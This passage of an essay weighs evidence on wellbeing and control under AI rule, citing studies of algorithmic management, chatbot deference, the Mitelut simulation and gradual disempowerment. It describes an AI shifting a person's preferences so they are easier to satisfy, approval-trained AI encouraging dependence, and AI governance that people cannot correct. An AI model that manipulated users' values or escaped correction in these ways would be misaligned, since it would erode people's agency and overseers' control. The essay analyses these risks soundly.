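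People may also find it demeaning to take orders from a machine. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes five studies. In some, participants took instructions and feedback from a manager built on GPT-3, an early language model. People under algorithmic management felt they had lower status and reported more negative emotions. If this reaction lasts, Lena could still feel somewhat inferior even if none of her neighbours were freer than she is. But these participants were used to human bosses, and grandchildren of Lena's who grew up with AI authority might resent it no more than people now resent traffic lights.

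Employers use software that manages workers mainly to get work done, so a benevolent AI might do less harm. But workers can go home in the evening and look for another job, which may make an overbearing system easier to tolerate.

### People who hand decisions to AI

People are often happy to let software make decisions as long as they keep a little influence over it. In experiments published in 2018, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey paid people to forecast students' test scores. Participants were much more willing to rely on an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only a few points, and they were more satisfied with the process. How much they could adjust the forecasts made little difference. People might therefore be content with an AI that gave them very little power over its decisions. Forecasting strangers' scores is trivial, though, and people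 may want more influence over decisions about their own lives.

In *Who's in Charge?*, the largest study of how people defer to chatbots, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) define someone as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked, rated 1.5 million of its own conversations with users from one week in December 2025. The ratings mostly concern the potential for disempowerment, because what a user really values is seldom clear from a transcript.

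Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, in which the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and under 1 per cent of those about software development. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, then came back to ask what to send next. Others called it "Master" and asked its permission for basic decisions. A few regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

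Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential more thumbs-up ratings than average. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people's short-term preferences may conflict with their long-term interests, or that people may simply like to defer. In either case, an AI that learned from approval ratings might encourage people to depend on it, and nobody could detect the problem from the ratings alone.

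The study did not measure wellbeing, and its definition of disempowerment leaves out political power. Sharma and colleagues think even a prisoner can be situationally empowered if he understands his position and acts on his own values. They also don't count deference alone as disempowerment. Lena could therefore be fully empowered in their sense while having no say over the AI that governs her.

There is less evidence on how dependence affects mood. In a 2025 trial by Cathy Fang and colleagues, 981 people used a chatbot for four weeks. Those who used it more each day tended to end up lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers did not decide how much each person used it, so loneliness may have led people to use it more.

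### Losing agency without feeling the loss

An AI could also take away people's control while doing exactly what they ask. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* that an AI rewarded for satisfying people's intentions will tend to change those intentions, because simple and predictable people are easier to satisfy.

They illustrate this with a simulation of a person choosing repeatedly among four options. Random events changed how much the person valued each one, but over 10,000 steps the person kept choosing all four. The researchers then added an AI that recommended whichever option it predicted the person would value most. Each recommendation also raised how much the person valued that option, by 1/200 of the size of the random changes. The person ended up choosing a single option, and collected more reward than without the AI. When the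 researchers put a hard limit on how far the AI could shift the values, the person kept choosing the other options too.

The result follows from the assumption that every recommendation makes an option more attractive, but real people get bored and sometimes want the opposite of what they are told to want. The simulation still illustrates how someone could have fewer options and score higher on a measure of satisfaction.

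Mitelut and colleagues doubt that people's psychological needs would protect them from losing power. They argue that even enslaved people could feel close to one another, competent at forced work and autonomous when picking from a few permitted options. They call the likely result "domestication". But if people can keep those feelings without power, losing power need not make them unhappy. Mitelut and colleagues define agency as having future options that lead to wellbeing, so losing it harms wellbeing partly by definition. They also accept that a safe AI that chose people's goals for them might promote wellbeing better than one that followed the goals people chose.

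*Gradual Disempowerment* traces people's loss of influence to changing incentives. Governments and companies now serve people's interests partly because they need their labour, taxes and custom. If AI does the work, this reason weakens. In the milder version, people remain rich through investments or government payments while machines make more and more economic decisions. In the harsher version, people can no longer afford land or energy. AI custody assumes that the milder version lasts, but the paper's main argument gives reason to doubt this.

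### Purpose without needed work

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy worries that people would lose their purpose. He calls this "ikigai risk", after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, and lists it separately from extinction and mass suffering. He argues that if machines do every job better and are more creative too, it is unclear what anyone would have left to contribute.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that with sufficiently advanced technology, even many leisure activities would lose their practical point, since a drug could replace exercise and a robot might be a better parent. But he thinks life could still be very good. People could have pleasure, rich experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake. They could also keep up traditions that require a human being to take part, and set themselves artificial purposes, as players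 do in a game. For example, someone could decide to climb a mountain without help, which an AI couldn't do for them.

VanderWeele and Teubner (2026), in *Flourishing Considerations for AI*, are less optimistic about handing activities over to AI. They argue that people can't outsource reasoning, creativity, relationships, meaning or joy without giving up part of a good life. Someone who has an AI write a song may get a better song, but misses the satisfaction and patience that come from writing one. VanderWeele and Teubner see AI's benefits as mostly instrumental, meaning useful for getting other things, but think it threatens things that are good in themselves.

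Bostrom, like VanderWeele and Teubner, values activities that people do for themselves. They disagree mainly about how readily people would keep doing these activities once a machine could do them better. VanderWeele and Teubner offer an argument rather than new data, and Bostrom's future is too remote to test. The findings on retired Germans suggest that people can be content without a job once nobody expects them to have one, but most of these retirees had years of work to look back on.

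Purpose is also separate from power, since someone can have a demanding job under a dictator or an idle life in a democracy. If lost purpose were the main harm of an AI-run world, giving people worthwhile projects might cure it, but giving them votes would not.

### Objections that don't depend on unhappiness

The November 2026 dispute over handing decisions to AI was mostly about safety and legitimacy, with little said about whether people would be happy. Mills reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying it makes sense for people to drive less once the cars are safer than human drivers. Mills also cited an interview in which Amodei favoured turning over "life-critical" decisions to AI, though Amodei has said that in many cases people will want to stay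 in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro reports that he distinguished an AI that completes a task, such as designing a cancer drug, from one that governs society, which he compared to autocracy. He also accused rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by its report. Five days later, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

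People who delegate a task can still decide what it is for. A passenger in a self-driving car, for example, gives up the steering but still chooses the destination. Studies of people who gladly delegate a task therefore provide little evidence about people who can no longer decide what the tasks are for.

Some objections to AI custody would stand even if everyone were content. Teslo asks when most of humanity would have consented to it. Someone can think it unjust to rule adults without their consent whether or not it makes them unhappy, and no survey of Lena's neighbours could prove that view wrong. *Gradual Disempowerment* likewise counts people's inability to direct resources towards their own ends as an enormous loss of human potential, even if their quality of life doesn't fall.

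Uncorrectable error threatens wellbeing regardless of how powerlessness feels. Suppose people would rate their lives at 7 out of 10 if they governed themselves and 8 under a benevolent AI, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the AI's behaviour changes permanently for the worse, after which they rate their lives at 2. The chance of this happening within a century is 63 per cent, and the expected average rating over the century is about 5.8, compared with 7 under self-government. Yet in every survey before the failure, people would rate their lives higher than if they had kept power.

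A formal right to overrule the AI would not be enough if nobody could tell when to use it. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will soon no longer understand finance, politics or science. Supporters of a handover can reply that human governments also make irreversible mistakes, including wars, and that a sufficiently capable AI might make fewer. Research on control and wellbeing can't show which arrangement is safer, because that depends on how often and how badly each would fail.
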